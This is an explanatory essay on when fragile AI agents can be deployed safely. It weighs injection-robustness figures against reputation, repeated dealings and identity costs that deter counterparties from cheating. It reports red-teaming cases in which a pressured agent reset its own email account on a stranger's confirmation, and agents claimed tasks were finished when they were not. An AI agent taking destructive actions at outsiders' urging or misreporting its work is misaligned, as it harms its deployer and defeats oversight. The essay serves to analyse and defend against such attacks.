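# Repeated Dealings and Reputation as Substitutes for Robustness in Deploying AI Agents

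## Two ways to make a fragile agent safe enough to deploy

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to plan and carry out tasks over many steps. While a chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, an agent can look up the order, decide whether the customer qualifies and send the money. An agent's deployer is the person or firm that puts it to work, and the deployer bears the losses first when something goes wrong. Its counterparties are the customers, suppliers, colleagues and other agents it deals with on the deployer's behalf.

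Because some counterparties cheat, engineers mostly try to build agents that nobody can trick. Long before AI, businesses protected themselves by dealing mainly with people who had good reason not to cheat, such as customers who wanted to come back, suppliers under contract, and anyone with a reputation to protect. How far this approach can substitute for an agent's own resistance depends on who can reach the agent, what they could gain by cheating it, and whether a cheat can return under a new name.

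Manipulation means getting an agent to act against its deployer's interest. A counterparty can keep trying to persuade the agent until it gives in, or make a false claim, such as that a parcel never came or that the manager already agreed to a discount. A counterparty or a stranger can also hide instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or an invoice, which is called prompt injection. Prompt injection can work because a language model receives both its deployer's orders and a stranger's document as text, and has no reliable way to tell which to follow.

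Persuasion alone can be enough to make an agent do damage. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave twenty AI researchers two weeks in February 2026 to try to break a handful of agents that had email accounts, file storage and control of their own virtual machines. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, a researcher got an agent to agree to keep a secret, then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, but the researcher kept pressing. The agent eventually raised the possibility of resetting its whole email account, asked the researcher rather than its owner to confirm, and then reset the account, losing access to its mail. Shapira and colleagues were looking for counterexamples and did not try to estimate how often such attempts succeed, so the case shows only that the weakness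 exists.

A fragile agent does its job with honest counterparties but often gives in to those who try to manipulate it.

### How robust the strongest agents are now

Robustness is how reliably an agent resists manipulation, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much more robust than the ones they replaced. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested the model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in third-party content, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

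The attacker in that test was a program, GPT-Red. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that it built an automated attacker because its latest models scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to distinguish good models from better ones. But OpenAI also trains its models against automated attackers of this type, so the 99.79% score partly reflects Astra's practice against this style of attack.

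Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 curated injection attacks on coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given scenario would succeed against Astra, and a 27.0% chance for Sol. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.21% each would give only about a 3% chance, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder than those behind the 0.21% figure. The attacks date from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so an attacker who could study Astra itself might succeed more often.

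Repeated attempts matter because an attacker who loses nothing by failing will try again. VentureBeat reported the figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards.

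If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's cumulative success rate would pass 78.6% on the eighth try (1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 0.79). It took about 200 tries, so some scenarios must have given way quickly while others held out almost indefinitely. A deployer who knows only the average cannot tell which kind it faces.

Anthropic's later models resist injection better. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model up to that point on an external injection benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5 does about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every injection test.

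The choice of model still makes an enormous difference. For PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test that ranks 22 models, the security vendor planted attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checked whether the attacker achieved something serious, like stealing data or installing ransomware. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against xAI's Grok 4.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, two Chinese models, came out near 50%. The margins of error are around four percentage points for Astra and Fable 5.2, so the gap between those two means little. (PromptArmor is in the business of AI security and has some interest in finding holes, though the ranking of models should suffer less from that than the absolute numbers.)

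All of these figures concern injection, which a dishonest customer may not need. OpenAI separately tested whether users could override the instructions of the developer who set up the model, and Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. But a customer who lies about a missing parcel isn't overriding any instructions, and the agent can follow them correctly and still pay out on a false claim. Resistance to injection may not even correlate with resistance to lies. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, though robust on the injection benchmark, accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The published success rates are therefore a rough guide at best to ordinary cheating by ordinary counterparties, and quite possibly too low.

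### The deployment rule

No agent in these tests is perfectly robust, so a deployer needs some way to decide how much robustness is enough. A simple rule is to deploy the agent if

B > r × s × L

Here B is the benefit per interaction, r is the attempt rate (the share of interactions in which someone tries to manipulate the agent), s is the success rate (the share of those attempts that work), and L is the average loss from a successful attempt. The right-hand side is the expected loss per interaction.

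B should be net of the mistakes an agent makes when nobody is attacking it, which are not negligible. When OpenAI gave Astra workplace tasks full of ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, 3.0% ended in an unintended outcome such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, even with a policy in place about when to stop and ask. OpenAI made those tasks hard on purpose, so everyday rates should be lower. The value of s also has to match how the deployer counts interactions. If one conversation leaves room for 200 tries, s for an agent like Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen is nearer 78.6% than 17.8%.

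In an example with invented numbers, an agent brings in $2 per interaction, half of all manipulation attempts work, and each success costs $200. The agent then breaks even at r = 2%, since 0.02 × 0.5 × $200 = $2. The table varies one number at a time.

| Who can reach the agent | r | s | L | Expected loss per interaction | Gain after loss (B = $2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known customers | 0.1% | 0.5 | $200 | $0.10 | $1.90 |
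| Break-even mix | 2% | 0.5 | $200 | $2.00 | $0 |
| Open public | 5% | 0.5 | $200 | $5.00 | −$3.00 |
| Open public, more robust agent | 5% | 0.2 | $200 | $2.00 | $0 |
| Open public, tighter limits on the agent | 5% | 0.5 | $80 | $2.00 | $0 |

The same fragile agent is profitable when only known customers can use it, but steadily loses money when anyone can. To serve the public without a loss, its deployer would have to reduce s from 0.5 to 0.2.

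Setting s = 0.5 is far too pessimistic for the best models, at least on injection. For others it is about right, going by PromptArmor's results. According to Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI acknowledged in March that sophisticated attempts succeeded roughly half the time before setting off its countermeasures.

Suppose instead that the deployer buys the most robust agent it can and gets s = 0.076, Astra's rate in PromptArmor's test. If the agent faces the public at r = 5%, the expected loss drops to $0.76 and the agent is worth deploying. On these numbers, robustness alone is enough, and the deployer doesn't need to care who the customers are. But this holds only while L is small. The agent stops being worth deploying once the average loss passes about $530, whereas the limit for the fragile agent among known customers is $4,000. That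 limit is higher because moving from the public to known customers cuts r fifty-fold in this example, while the better model cuts s less than seven-fold. The attempt rates are assumptions, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, a deployer that wants to give an agent authority over larger sums may gain more from choosing its counterparties than from choosing its model.

The deployer can also lower L directly by limiting what the agent may do. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sort agents that handle money into four levels of autonomy. A level 0 agent only gives advice. A level 1 agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. A level 2 agent transacts broadly within a policy, and people review its work periodically. At level 3, people set only the overall goals and constraints. Moving an agent down a level caps the damage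 it can do. A model's own caution also helps. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse.

Limits usually reduce B as well. A refund agent that must ask a person before every refund saves its deployer little. That leaves two ways to make a fragile agent safe enough without narrowing its job. The deployer can make the agent harder to fool, which lowers s, or have it deal with counterparties who seldom try to fool it, which lowers r. A known customer who hopes for years of future business has more to lose by cheating than a stranger with a throwaway account.

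Some developers already rely on the second way. OpenClaw, the open-source software behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, comes with security advice that its agents are not meant for use by many people at once, and that untrusted parties should not get direct access to an agent's message channels. Shapira and colleagues deliberately departed from that advice. The breaches they report are therefore a fair test of what happens when r is high, but they give little evidence about how the same agent would behave among people its owner trusts, as its developers intended.

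People also fall for invented stories, forged invoices and callers who pretend to be the boss. Lang reported that OpenAI has come to see prompt injection as a problem like social engineering, the security term for conning a firm's employees. Firms employ people who can be fooled, and they adjust their precautions to how well they know the customer. They ship on credit to established accounts, ask strangers to pay first, and let a junior clerk handle regular customers alone while a manager checks anything odd from a new one. Experiments such as Anthropic's Project Vend, in which an AI agent ran a small office shop, can partly show how willing customers are to talk an agent into a bad deal.

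### Where the rule can mislead

The rule uses average losses, which can hide a rare but very large one. Suppose L is $200 because 999 successful attacks in a thousand cost $100 each and the remaining one costs $100,100. A small firm with 100 interactions a day and known customers (r = 0.1%, s = 0.5) would suffer the large loss about once in 55 years, and under the rule it should deploy the agent. But the agent brings in only $73,000 a year, so the firm may not survive if the large loss comes in the first year. A big retailer can absorb the same loss and should follow the average, but the small firm needs to consider the worst loss its agent's permissions allow. Such uneven losses are especially plausible where agents move money, since payments can be irreversible and, as Mao and colleagues argue, a compromise in one part of a financial system can cascade into others.

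L also includes only the deployer's losses. If a manipulated agent leaks a customer's medical records, much of the harm falls on the customer, so an agent can satisfy the rule by a wide margin while doing more harm than good.

It is hard to measure r. An honest customer may forward an email in which a stranger has planted instructions, so the attempt rate has to include attempts by anyone whose words reach the agent, not just people the deployer has a relationship with. Successful manipulation may also go unnoticed. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. A deployer that relies on its agent's own reports will therefore tend to miss successful manipulation.

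Worst of all, r can rise suddenly. A trick that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on the others, and it keeps working until someone changes the agent. Once people share the trick, more of them try it and more of their attempts succeed. In the example, if r rises from 0.1% to 5% and s from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected loss rises from ten cents to $9 per interaction, and this can happen as fast as a post spreads. A deployer should therefore be careful about what it infers from a first year with few attempts. A low attempt rate may mean that its counterparties have good reason not to cheat, but it would look the same if none of them had yet found out how easy cheating is.

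## Why a known counterparty who expects to return may not cheat

Suppose a café buys coffee every month from a wholesaler that uses a fragile AI agent for customer service. The café's owner knows that a made-up story about a spoiled delivery gets a refund about half the time. The owner may still choose not to lie, because the wholesaler could find out and close the account. Whether that threat deters the owner depends on several quantities, most of which a deployer can estimate or change.

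### Weighing one refund against future business

Let g be the counterparty's gain from a successful manipulation. An attempt succeeds with probability s, so its expected gain is s × g. The deployer catches the counterparty with probability p, whether or not the attempt succeeds, and then stops dealing with it.

Let v be what the counterparty gains from one month of honest dealing. Next month's gain is worth only δv today, where δ is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight covers impatience and also the chance that the relationship ends for some other reason. If the owner values a dollar next month at 99 cents, and there is a 91% chance that the two firms will still be doing business, δ is about 0.9. The month after that is worth δ²v, and so on, and the whole series δv + δ²v + δ³v + … adds up to δv/(1 − δ). This is the continuation value, the future that a cheat puts at risk. An attempt does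 not pay if

s × g ≤ p × δv/(1 − δ)

In an example with invented numbers, cheating the wholesaler's agent would gain the owner g = $200 and succeeds with probability s = 0.5, so the expected gain is $100. Each future period of trade is worth v = $20 to the owner, and with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, all future trade is worth $180. If the probability of being caught is p = 0.6, the owner expects to lose $108 by cheating and refrains. If p = 0.4, the expected loss is only $72 and cheating is profitable. The wholesaler can still deter cheating at p = 0.4 by capping refunds at $100, which cuts the expected gain to $50, or by using a more robust agent with s = 0.1, which cuts it to $20.

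| Change from the example | Expected gain from cheating | Future at risk | Lowest p that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $180 | 56% |
| Smaller prize (g = $100) | $50 | $180 | 28% |
| More robust agent (s = 0.1) | $20 | $180 | 11% |
| Steadier relationship (δ = 0.95) | $100 | $380 | 26% |
| Shakier relationship (δ = 0.8) | $100 | $80 | none |
| Larger prize (g = $2,000) | $1,000 | $180 | none |
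| Larger prize, more robust agent | $200 | $180 | none |

The owner might plan to cheat every month until the wholesaler notices. If p stays the same from month to month, this plan breaks even with honest dealing at p = 56%, just as a single attempt does. Honest dealing is worth v/(1 − δ), or $200 counting the current month. Cheating every month is worth (v + sg)/(1 − δ(1 − p)), which comes to $261 at p = 0.4 and $187.50 at p = 0.6.

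In the deployment rule, r is then roughly the share of interactions in which this condition fails and the counterparty knows a trick worth trying. Greater robustness, meaning a lower s, therefore reduces the damage that attempts do and makes some attempts not worth making. At p = 0.4, cheating stops being worthwhile for the café's owner once s falls to 0.36, even though an agent that gives in to a third of all attempts is still very fragile by the standards of late 2026.

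Robustness may also raise p, the chance that an attempt to cheat is caught, since an agent that sees through a trick can report it and an agent that falls for it usually won't. Suppose the wholesaler catches 20% of the attempts that work and 60% of those that fail. Then p is 40% when half of all attempts work, but 56% when only a tenth do. This assumes that the wholesaler treats a failed attempt as an offence. If it only refuses, the counterparty risks little by trying.

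### The threat has to be believable

Game theorists study this situation as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times. Their central result is the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a general version for players who value future payoffs, but less than present ones. Each player has a floor, the payoff that the others cannot push it below. If two players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that leaves both above their floors can be sustained as an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by departing from it. With more players, the theorem needs a further technical condition.

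In an older and simpler version, due to the economist James Friedman, everyone cooperates until somebody cheats, and then they treat each other forever as they would in a single encounter. For this to work, the most a player can gain by cheating once must be no more than δ/(1 − δ) times what the player loses in each later period, according to Wolitzky's (2022) survey of this literature, *Cooperation in Large Societies*. The café's condition reduces to this one when p = 1, so the café example is Friedman's version with imperfect detection.

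But the theorem shows only that honesty can last, and many worse outcomes can last too. If the wholesaler makes $30 a month from the café, it may indefinitely put up with the café padding its claims by $10 every month, because that is still better than having no account. Patience isn't enough to make the parties honest. They also need a shared understanding of what counts as cheating and what follows from it, and a deployer that wants one should state it early.

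The deployer must also be willing to carry out the threat. Fudenberg and Maskin stress that those who punish must have an interest in punishing. Closing the café's account costs the wholesaler $30 a month and doesn't recover the refund, so a shrewd owner may expect to be forgiven. Friedman's version avoids this problem because, after one breach, each side expects the other to behave badly from then on, so neither gains by continuing to cooperate. That seems realistic here, since an owner who has found a trick that works will probably use it again.

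Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, consider specialized enforcers, such as police or courts, who punish at a loss to themselves. In their model, enforcers punish because everyone else would stop cooperating if they didn't. When the enforcers' sanctions are strong enough, the best arrangement is for them to punish a cheat once, as harshly as they can, and for everyone to resume cooperating immediately afterward. Adding a boycott would backfire, because it would reduce the future cooperation that makes punishing worthwhile for the enforcers.

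A deployer is in a similar position, except that it is usually also the victim. If it can reverse a false refund and charge a fee, it keeps the customer's business and has little reason to overlook the cheating. If it can only expel the customer, it loses business every time it punishes someone, and its staff will be tempted not to act. How far a deployer can write such charges into its contracts is a separate question.

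### Regular customers with nothing to lose

The café's reason to stay honest depends on how much worse off it would be buying elsewhere. If another wholesaler sells the same beans at the same price, v is close to zero, and the café has little reason to stay honest even if it has bought from the same wholesaler for ten years.

In the classic treatment of this point, the roles are reversed and the seller is the one who might cheat. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a market in which no court enforces promises and a seller can secretly deliver poor goods. They also assume that customers share all information freely, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. This makes the threat of lost business as strong as possible, yet every firm still cheats if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because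 it has no future profit to lose. Sellers stay honest only when the price is far enough above cost that the lost profits would outweigh the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler liken this premium to "protection money" paid by customers.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), the working paper behind a 1983 article, calculates the premium needed to deter cheating. Suppose good work costs a seller $100, the worst work it can get away with costs $60, and the interest rate is 10% per period. The premium is the interest rate times the saving from cheating, or $4. At a price of $104, a seller who cuts quality once and leaves makes $44. A seller who always does good work makes $4 now and $4 in every later period, which is also worth $44 today.

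The premium needed to keep the seller honest is only $4 if customers always discover poor quality after one period. If they notice it only 40% of the time, the premium rises to $10 under Shapiro's formula. It also rises when customers forgive poor quality, find out about it late or seldom buy, just as it does when the interest rate is higher.

Shapiro's formula is the café's condition solved for v, with (1 − δ)/δ as the interest rate. At p = 0.4, the café would stay honest if its account were worth $27.78 a month instead of $20. The wholesaler could make up the difference with a loyalty discount of about $8 a month, but it would have to give the discount to every similar customer, including those who would never have cheated. If the agent brings in $2 per interaction, as in the earlier example, the discount pays for itself only if each customer uses the agent at least four times a month.

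Some relationships have a high v without any discount, because one side has put money into them that it cannot get back. Klein and Leffler give the example of a franchisee who builds on land that the parent company owns and leases out. The franchisee loses the fixtures if the parent company ends the arrangement, so it has reason to behave even if its prices leave no premium. The same is true of a supplier that has retooled a production line for one buyer, or a customer that has connected its stock system to the wholesaler's. A fragile agent is safer dealing with such counterparties than with a long-standing customer who could easily switch.

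### Who notices, remembers and punishes

A shopkeeper who serves customers in person can notice a false claim, remember who made it and refuse to serve that person again. A fragile agent may be unable to do any of this. If it accepted the false claim, it has nothing to report. Many agents also begin each conversation with no record of earlier ones unless the deployer's software supplies one. If a counterparty's account is closed because they talked the agent into a refund, they can try to talk it into reopening the account.

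The café loses its account only if the wholesaler notices the false claim, records it against the right customer and acts on the record, so p is the product of three probabilities. If they are 80%, 90% and 80%, p is 58%, just above the 56% needed to deter cheating in the example. If the café talks its way out of half the punishments, p drops to 29%. An agent with discretion to forgive can therefore make cheating profitable even when detection is good.

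Delayed detection weakens deterrence as much as leniency does. Suppose the wholesaler checks refunds against returned stock once a quarter and always catches false ones. The café can make three monthly attempts before the check, with a combined expected value of $271 today. The business it loses afterwards is worth only $146, so the café is not deterred. If the wholesaler checked monthly, with equally reliable detection, the café would gain $100 and lose $180, which would deter it.

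Forgetting weakens the threat in the same way. Klein and Leffler note that if customers forget, or if new customers who don't know the seller's history keep arriving, cheating becomes more attractive and the price needed to keep sellers honest rises. If the wholesaler wipes its records after six months and takes the café back, the café risks at most $84, which is less than it expects to gain by cheating. Keeping the records for eight months is enough to deter the café, but only if the wholesaler always catches the cheating.

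This suggests keeping detection, memory and punishment outside the agent's control. The deployer can compare refunds with stock counts and delivery scans, which no one can change by persuading the agent. It can store the result under the customer's account, where the agent can read but not edit it, and have a separate system suspend accounts, with a person to hear appeals. A second AI model checking the first is a weaker safeguard if both come from the same developer, because the same story may well fool both.

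A strict system will sometimes punish honest customers. If the café has a 5% risk each month of losing its account through no fault of its own, its future business is worth less, and honesty is less likely to preserve it. At p = 0.6, the expected penalty for cheating falls from $108 to $68, which is too low to deter the café from cheating for a $100 gain. Even a 1% monthly risk lowers the penalty to $97. A deployer that expels customers on weak evidence may therefore get more cheating from those who remain.

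### When the same parties rarely meet twice

Many customers deal with any one firm only once or twice, so they have little to lose if they cheat it and it refuses to deal with them again. Other firms might punish them instead. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that this can deter cheating even when everyone knows only what happened in their own dealings.

In the model in Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023), players meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma without learning who their partners are. Each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Everyone starts by cooperating. Anyone who cheats, or meets a cheat, cheats every partner from then on. One act of cheating therefore spreads through the population and eventually reaches the person who started it, so a patient player doesn't want to cheat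 first.

The arrangement has two problems. Someone who has just met a cheat may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse, so the threat of punishment isn't credible. A single mistake also ends cooperation permanently. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found a remedy for both. In the simplest version, as Pei explains, the players all observe a random number after each round, and for some values they all return to cooperating. These amnesties make the punishment mild enough that players will pass it on, but still severe enough to deter them from cheating first. They also keep small random errors from doing much harm.

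Ellison's remedy doesn't work when some people cheat no matter what. Wolitzky describes results, obtained with the economist Takuo Sugaya, showing that if each member of an anonymous population has even a small chance of being a committed cheat, nearly everybody in a large enough population cheats, however patient they are. One more cheat among many barely changes what others experience, so no one has much reason not to cheat. Letting players recognize each other doesn't fix this if any given pair meets too rarely. An agent that serves the public will meet some committed cheats, so its deployer should not count on this sort of diffuse punishment.

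Buying and selling also poses a particular difficulty. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who punishes by cheating gains from it in that round, but a buyer who has received shoddy goods gains nothing by refusing to buy from the next seller, who is probably honest. Pei shows that punishment therefore fails to spread. For the same reason, a wholesaler that one café has cheated will not turn away other cafés. Theorists have built strategies that avoid this problem by delaying punishment until after a long opening phase, but it is hard to picture real firms coordinating on one.

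Information about who did what works much better. Kandori shows that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. In the model Wolitzky describes, gossip, in which partners tell each other what they think of everyone else, also makes cooperation possible again under fairly mild conditions.

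For deployers, the practical equivalents are trade references, shared fraud lists and ratings. These raise both the chance that a cheat faces some consequence and the amount it stands to lose. If every wholesaler in town will hear about the false refund, the café can no longer switch to one that sells the same beans at the same price, and v rises from almost nothing to the full value of being able to buy coffee on normal terms. This assumes that the café cannot come back under another name.

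### Last dealings

A counterparty who knows that the relationship is about to end has little future business to lose by cheating. If the café will close after three more orders, it has at most $60 of future business with the wholesaler, so even certain detection would not deter an attempt to cheat worth $100.

In theory, a known last round undermines cooperation in every earlier round. When two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 50 times, both cheat in round 50, because nothing follows it. Nothing they do in round 49 can then affect round 50, so they cheat in round 49 as well, and so on back to round 1. Klein and Leffler note that, by the same reasoning, the quality premium fails if everyone knows a date after which the firm will not produce.

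Real people often cooperate for much of a prisoner's dilemma that is repeated a fixed number of times. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains how rational players could do so. In its model, one player believes there is a small chance that the other is a "tit-for-tat" player, who starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. A rational player then has reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because letting cheating go unpunished would reveal that they aren't a tit-for-tat player, and cooperation would collapse. So both players cooperate until near the end.

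Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone cheats has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the game's length. Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 1.5 and the victim gets −1. If there is a one-in-ten chance that one player is playing tit-for-tat, their formula rules out cheating while more than 73 rounds remain, at least in equilibria that the players couldn't both improve on. They say the bound is loose and cheating may be confined to far fewer rounds.

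If the café's owner suspects that the wholesaler always closes the accounts of cheats, the wholesaler has reason to do so even when a particular case isn't worth the trouble. If it obviously lets one cheat off, it can lose that reputation. Automatic account controls help because customers know that a fixed rule allows no exceptions.

Uncertainty about when the dealings will end also discourages cheating. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible. An open-ended account is therefore safer than a fixed-term one, other things equal. When a customer gives notice or a supply contract enters its final month, the deployer should lower the agent's limits or put a person in charge, because the counterparty's good record is then a poor guide to what it will do next.

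### Prizes larger than the relationship

The most that the café can lose is $180. With s = 0.5, any prize above $360 is worth trying for even if the wholesaler is certain to find out. The loss of future business therefore puts a ceiling on what a fragile agent can safely handle. Solving the condition for g gives

g ≤ p × δv/((1 − δ) × s)

which is $216 at p = 0.6 and $144 at p = 0.4. A deployer can use this as a credit limit, setting the largest refund or payment that the agent may approve for a given customer without a person's consent. A more robust agent with s = 0.1 could go up to $720 at p = 0.4.

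Deployers tend to raise such limits for customers with good records, which can increase the temptation to cheat. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this with the roles reversed: the AI agent sells a service, and it or whoever controls it may steal the customers' money. A better reputation attracts more business, which increases both the income the agent would lose by cheating and the sum it could steal. Some losses from cheating, such as the expense of setting up again, don't grow with that sum, so the agents that customers trust most can have the strongest reason to cheat.

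The same thing can happen to a wholesaler that trusts a café. If the café's orders and refund limit both grow tenfold, the two sides of the condition grow in proportion, so whether it holds doesn't change. But if the wholesaler raises the limit only because five years have passed without trouble, g rises while v stays the same, and a café that intends to cheat could behave well for those five years to get the higher limit.

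### Desperate firms and disloyal employees

A customer that badly needs cash this week gives little weight to next month. At δ = 0.5, the café's future dealings are worth only $20 to it, so no detection system would deter a $100 gamble. An insolvent firm that expects to close is even harder to deter, because it loses nothing when the wholesaler cuts it off and may have no money left to repay. A counterparty's finances can worsen quickly, and it has good reason to hide this, so late payments and sudden changes in ordering are reasons to tighten the agent's limits, even for a long-standing customer.

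The firm's interests may also differ from those of the person typing. A sales representative at a long-standing supplier might earn a commission on an inflated order and plan to leave before anyone notices, so only the supplier would bear the loss of the account. The relevant v and δ are therefore those of whoever decides whether to cheat.

### Manipulation that looks like bargaining

A buyer who says that a rival has offered a lower price may be lying, exaggerating or telling the truth. Human sales staff hear such claims every day and are skeptical of them. A fragile agent may believe them and cut its price every time, and nobody at the firm will see anything unusual in the records.

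Repeated dealing offers little protection against this. Suppose a made-up story gets the café $10 off its monthly bill 90% of the time, with a 2% chance that the wholesaler will recognize the lie and end the relationship. Each attempt gains $9 on average, against an expected loss of only $3.60. Over a year the café would gain about $108, slightly more than it would expect from one false refund, at far less risk. The wholesaler could raise p by treating every doubtful claim as an offence, but it would then drive away honest customers who were only haggling. A fixed minimum price for the agent's offers would be simpler.

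The folk theorem also permits a steady squeeze of this kind. As long as the account still makes money, the wholesaler may rather put up with the squeeze than quarrel. A deployer could therefore see very few scandals among its regular customers and still lose a lot of money to them.

### Motives other than money

Klein and Leffler assume that the managers of firms care only about wealth and place no value on honesty itself. Many people would not falsely claim that a delivery was spoiled even if they were sure to get away with it, so a customer may not cheat even when the condition fails. Experiments can measure how often people behave better than such models predict.

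Some people will attack an agent even when they have nothing to gain financially. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers broke the agents while looking for weaknesses. A known customer or a colleague can do the same out of curiosity, a grudge or the wish to show off. One could count the attacker's satisfaction as part of g, but the deployer can't measure it, and a cap on refunds doesn't reduce it. Someone who is angry with the deployer may also not mind losing the relationship.

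## What anonymity and cheap new identities change

Closing the café's account is a real threat only if the owner can't open another one the next day, which depends on what the wholesaler knows about its customers.

### Anonymous, pseudonymous and identifiable counterparties

A counterparty is anonymous when nothing connects one of its dealings with the next. For example, someone might open a shop's chat window without logging in, lie to get a discount code and leave. The shop's agent can refuse the request, but if the lie works, the shop can't recognize that person and refuse them next time.

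A counterparty with a lasting pseudonym uses one name across many dealings without revealing who is behind it. Marketplace usernames and blockchain addresses work this way. The deployer can close the account, warn others about the name and keep any deposit. A pseudonym can therefore have a reputation worth protecting, as it does even in criminal markets. But the most the counterparty can lose as a penalty is the name and the money attached to it.

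A counterparty is legally identifiable when the deployer can link the account to a person or company that a court can reach. The deployer can then demand its money back, sue or report a crime, and a cheat who picks a new username still owes the debt. These remedies are slow, and few firms would sue a foreign customer over a $200 refund. Legal identity also deters nobody if the deployer keeps no records. A shop that takes cards in its customers' real names but never checks who has claimed refunds before will treat a repeat claimant like a new customer.

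### When a new account costs $5

Suppose the wholesaler accepts any customer with an email address, and opening a new account costs the café's owner $5 in money and trouble. If the new account comes with the same terms as the old one, getting caught costs the owner $5 and not the $180 that the future business is worth. At p = 0.6, the expected penalty falls from $108 to $3. If c is the cost of replacing an identity, and c is less than the continuation value, an attempt does not pay when

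s × g ≤ p × c

With a prize of g = $200, the wholesaler's agent is safe only if s is at most 1.5%. The 0.21% failure rate that OpenAI reported for Astra on injected instructions would be low enough, but the 2.4% that PromptArmor measured for Gemini 4 Carbon would be too high. Neither test covers false claims about spoiled coffee.

Patience no longer helps, because δ has dropped out of the condition. An owner who expects to trade for thirty years has no more to lose than one who plans to close next month. Even if the wholesaler caught every attempt, the highest safe s would rise only from 1.5% to 2.5%. The wholesaler could lower the refund limit, but at s = 0.5 and p = 0.6 the largest refund its agent could safely approve is $6, compared with $216 when the café couldn't come back. To keep the $200 refund at the same s and p, it would have to raise c to at least $167.

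A real café is harder to replace than an email address because it has a delivery address, a bank account and perhaps a credit line that took a year to earn. If the wholesaler ties its records to the delivery address, the owner needs an accomplice with another address to return under a new identity. Someone who buys gift cards or software licences doesn't, so the same agent with the same refund policy can be safe for the coffee wholesaler and unsafe for a business that sells those products.

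### Why honest newcomers pay for whitewashing

Whitewashing means dropping a damaged identity and starting again with a clean one. A deployer can discourage it by treating new accounts worse than old ones. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this in a community where many players with limited lifetimes are repeatedly matched at random and can take a new name at any time. The players can still cooperate a good deal if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with good reputations. A cheat who takes a new name has to go through that treatment again.

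The wholesaler can't tell a returning cheat from a café that opened last week, so any charge on new accounts falls on both. To raise the cost of coming back from $5 to $167, it would have to charge new accounts prices high enough to cancel the café's $20 monthly gain for 22 months. An honest newcomer's account would then be worth about $18 instead of $180. A person would also have to approve refunds during those months, because a customer who has just started paying the higher prices has almost nothing to lose by cheating the agent. With a more robust agent (s = 0.1), two months of higher prices would be enough.

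Friedman and Resnick prove that, when players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains much more cooperation than dues do. A community could instead welcome every newcomer and threaten to stop cooperating altogether if one of them cheated, but this would work only if nobody ever made a mistake, because even rare mistakes would soon trigger the collapse.

An entry fee lets the deployer trust newcomers at once, but it keeps out anyone who expects to gain less than the fee. The wholesaler's fee would be about $162, so a café planning to place a few small orders would go elsewhere. A refundable deposit of the same size is much cheaper for honest customers. If the café's owner values a dollar next month at 99 cents, locking up $162 costs about $1.60 a month. But the owner has to find the $162 and trust the wholesaler not to invent an offence and keep the deposit.

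Friedman and Resnick also consider pseudonyms that nobody can replace. A certifying body checks that each person receives only one identifier for a given community, and signs it using a cryptographic method that hides the identifier from the body. Nobody can then work out who is behind a name, but a cheat who ruins their name can't get a second one. Newcomers no longer need to pay dues, because a clean name belongs to someone who has never cheated there. However, an honest mistake or a stolen name can permanently damage a person's standing.

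### Many identities at once

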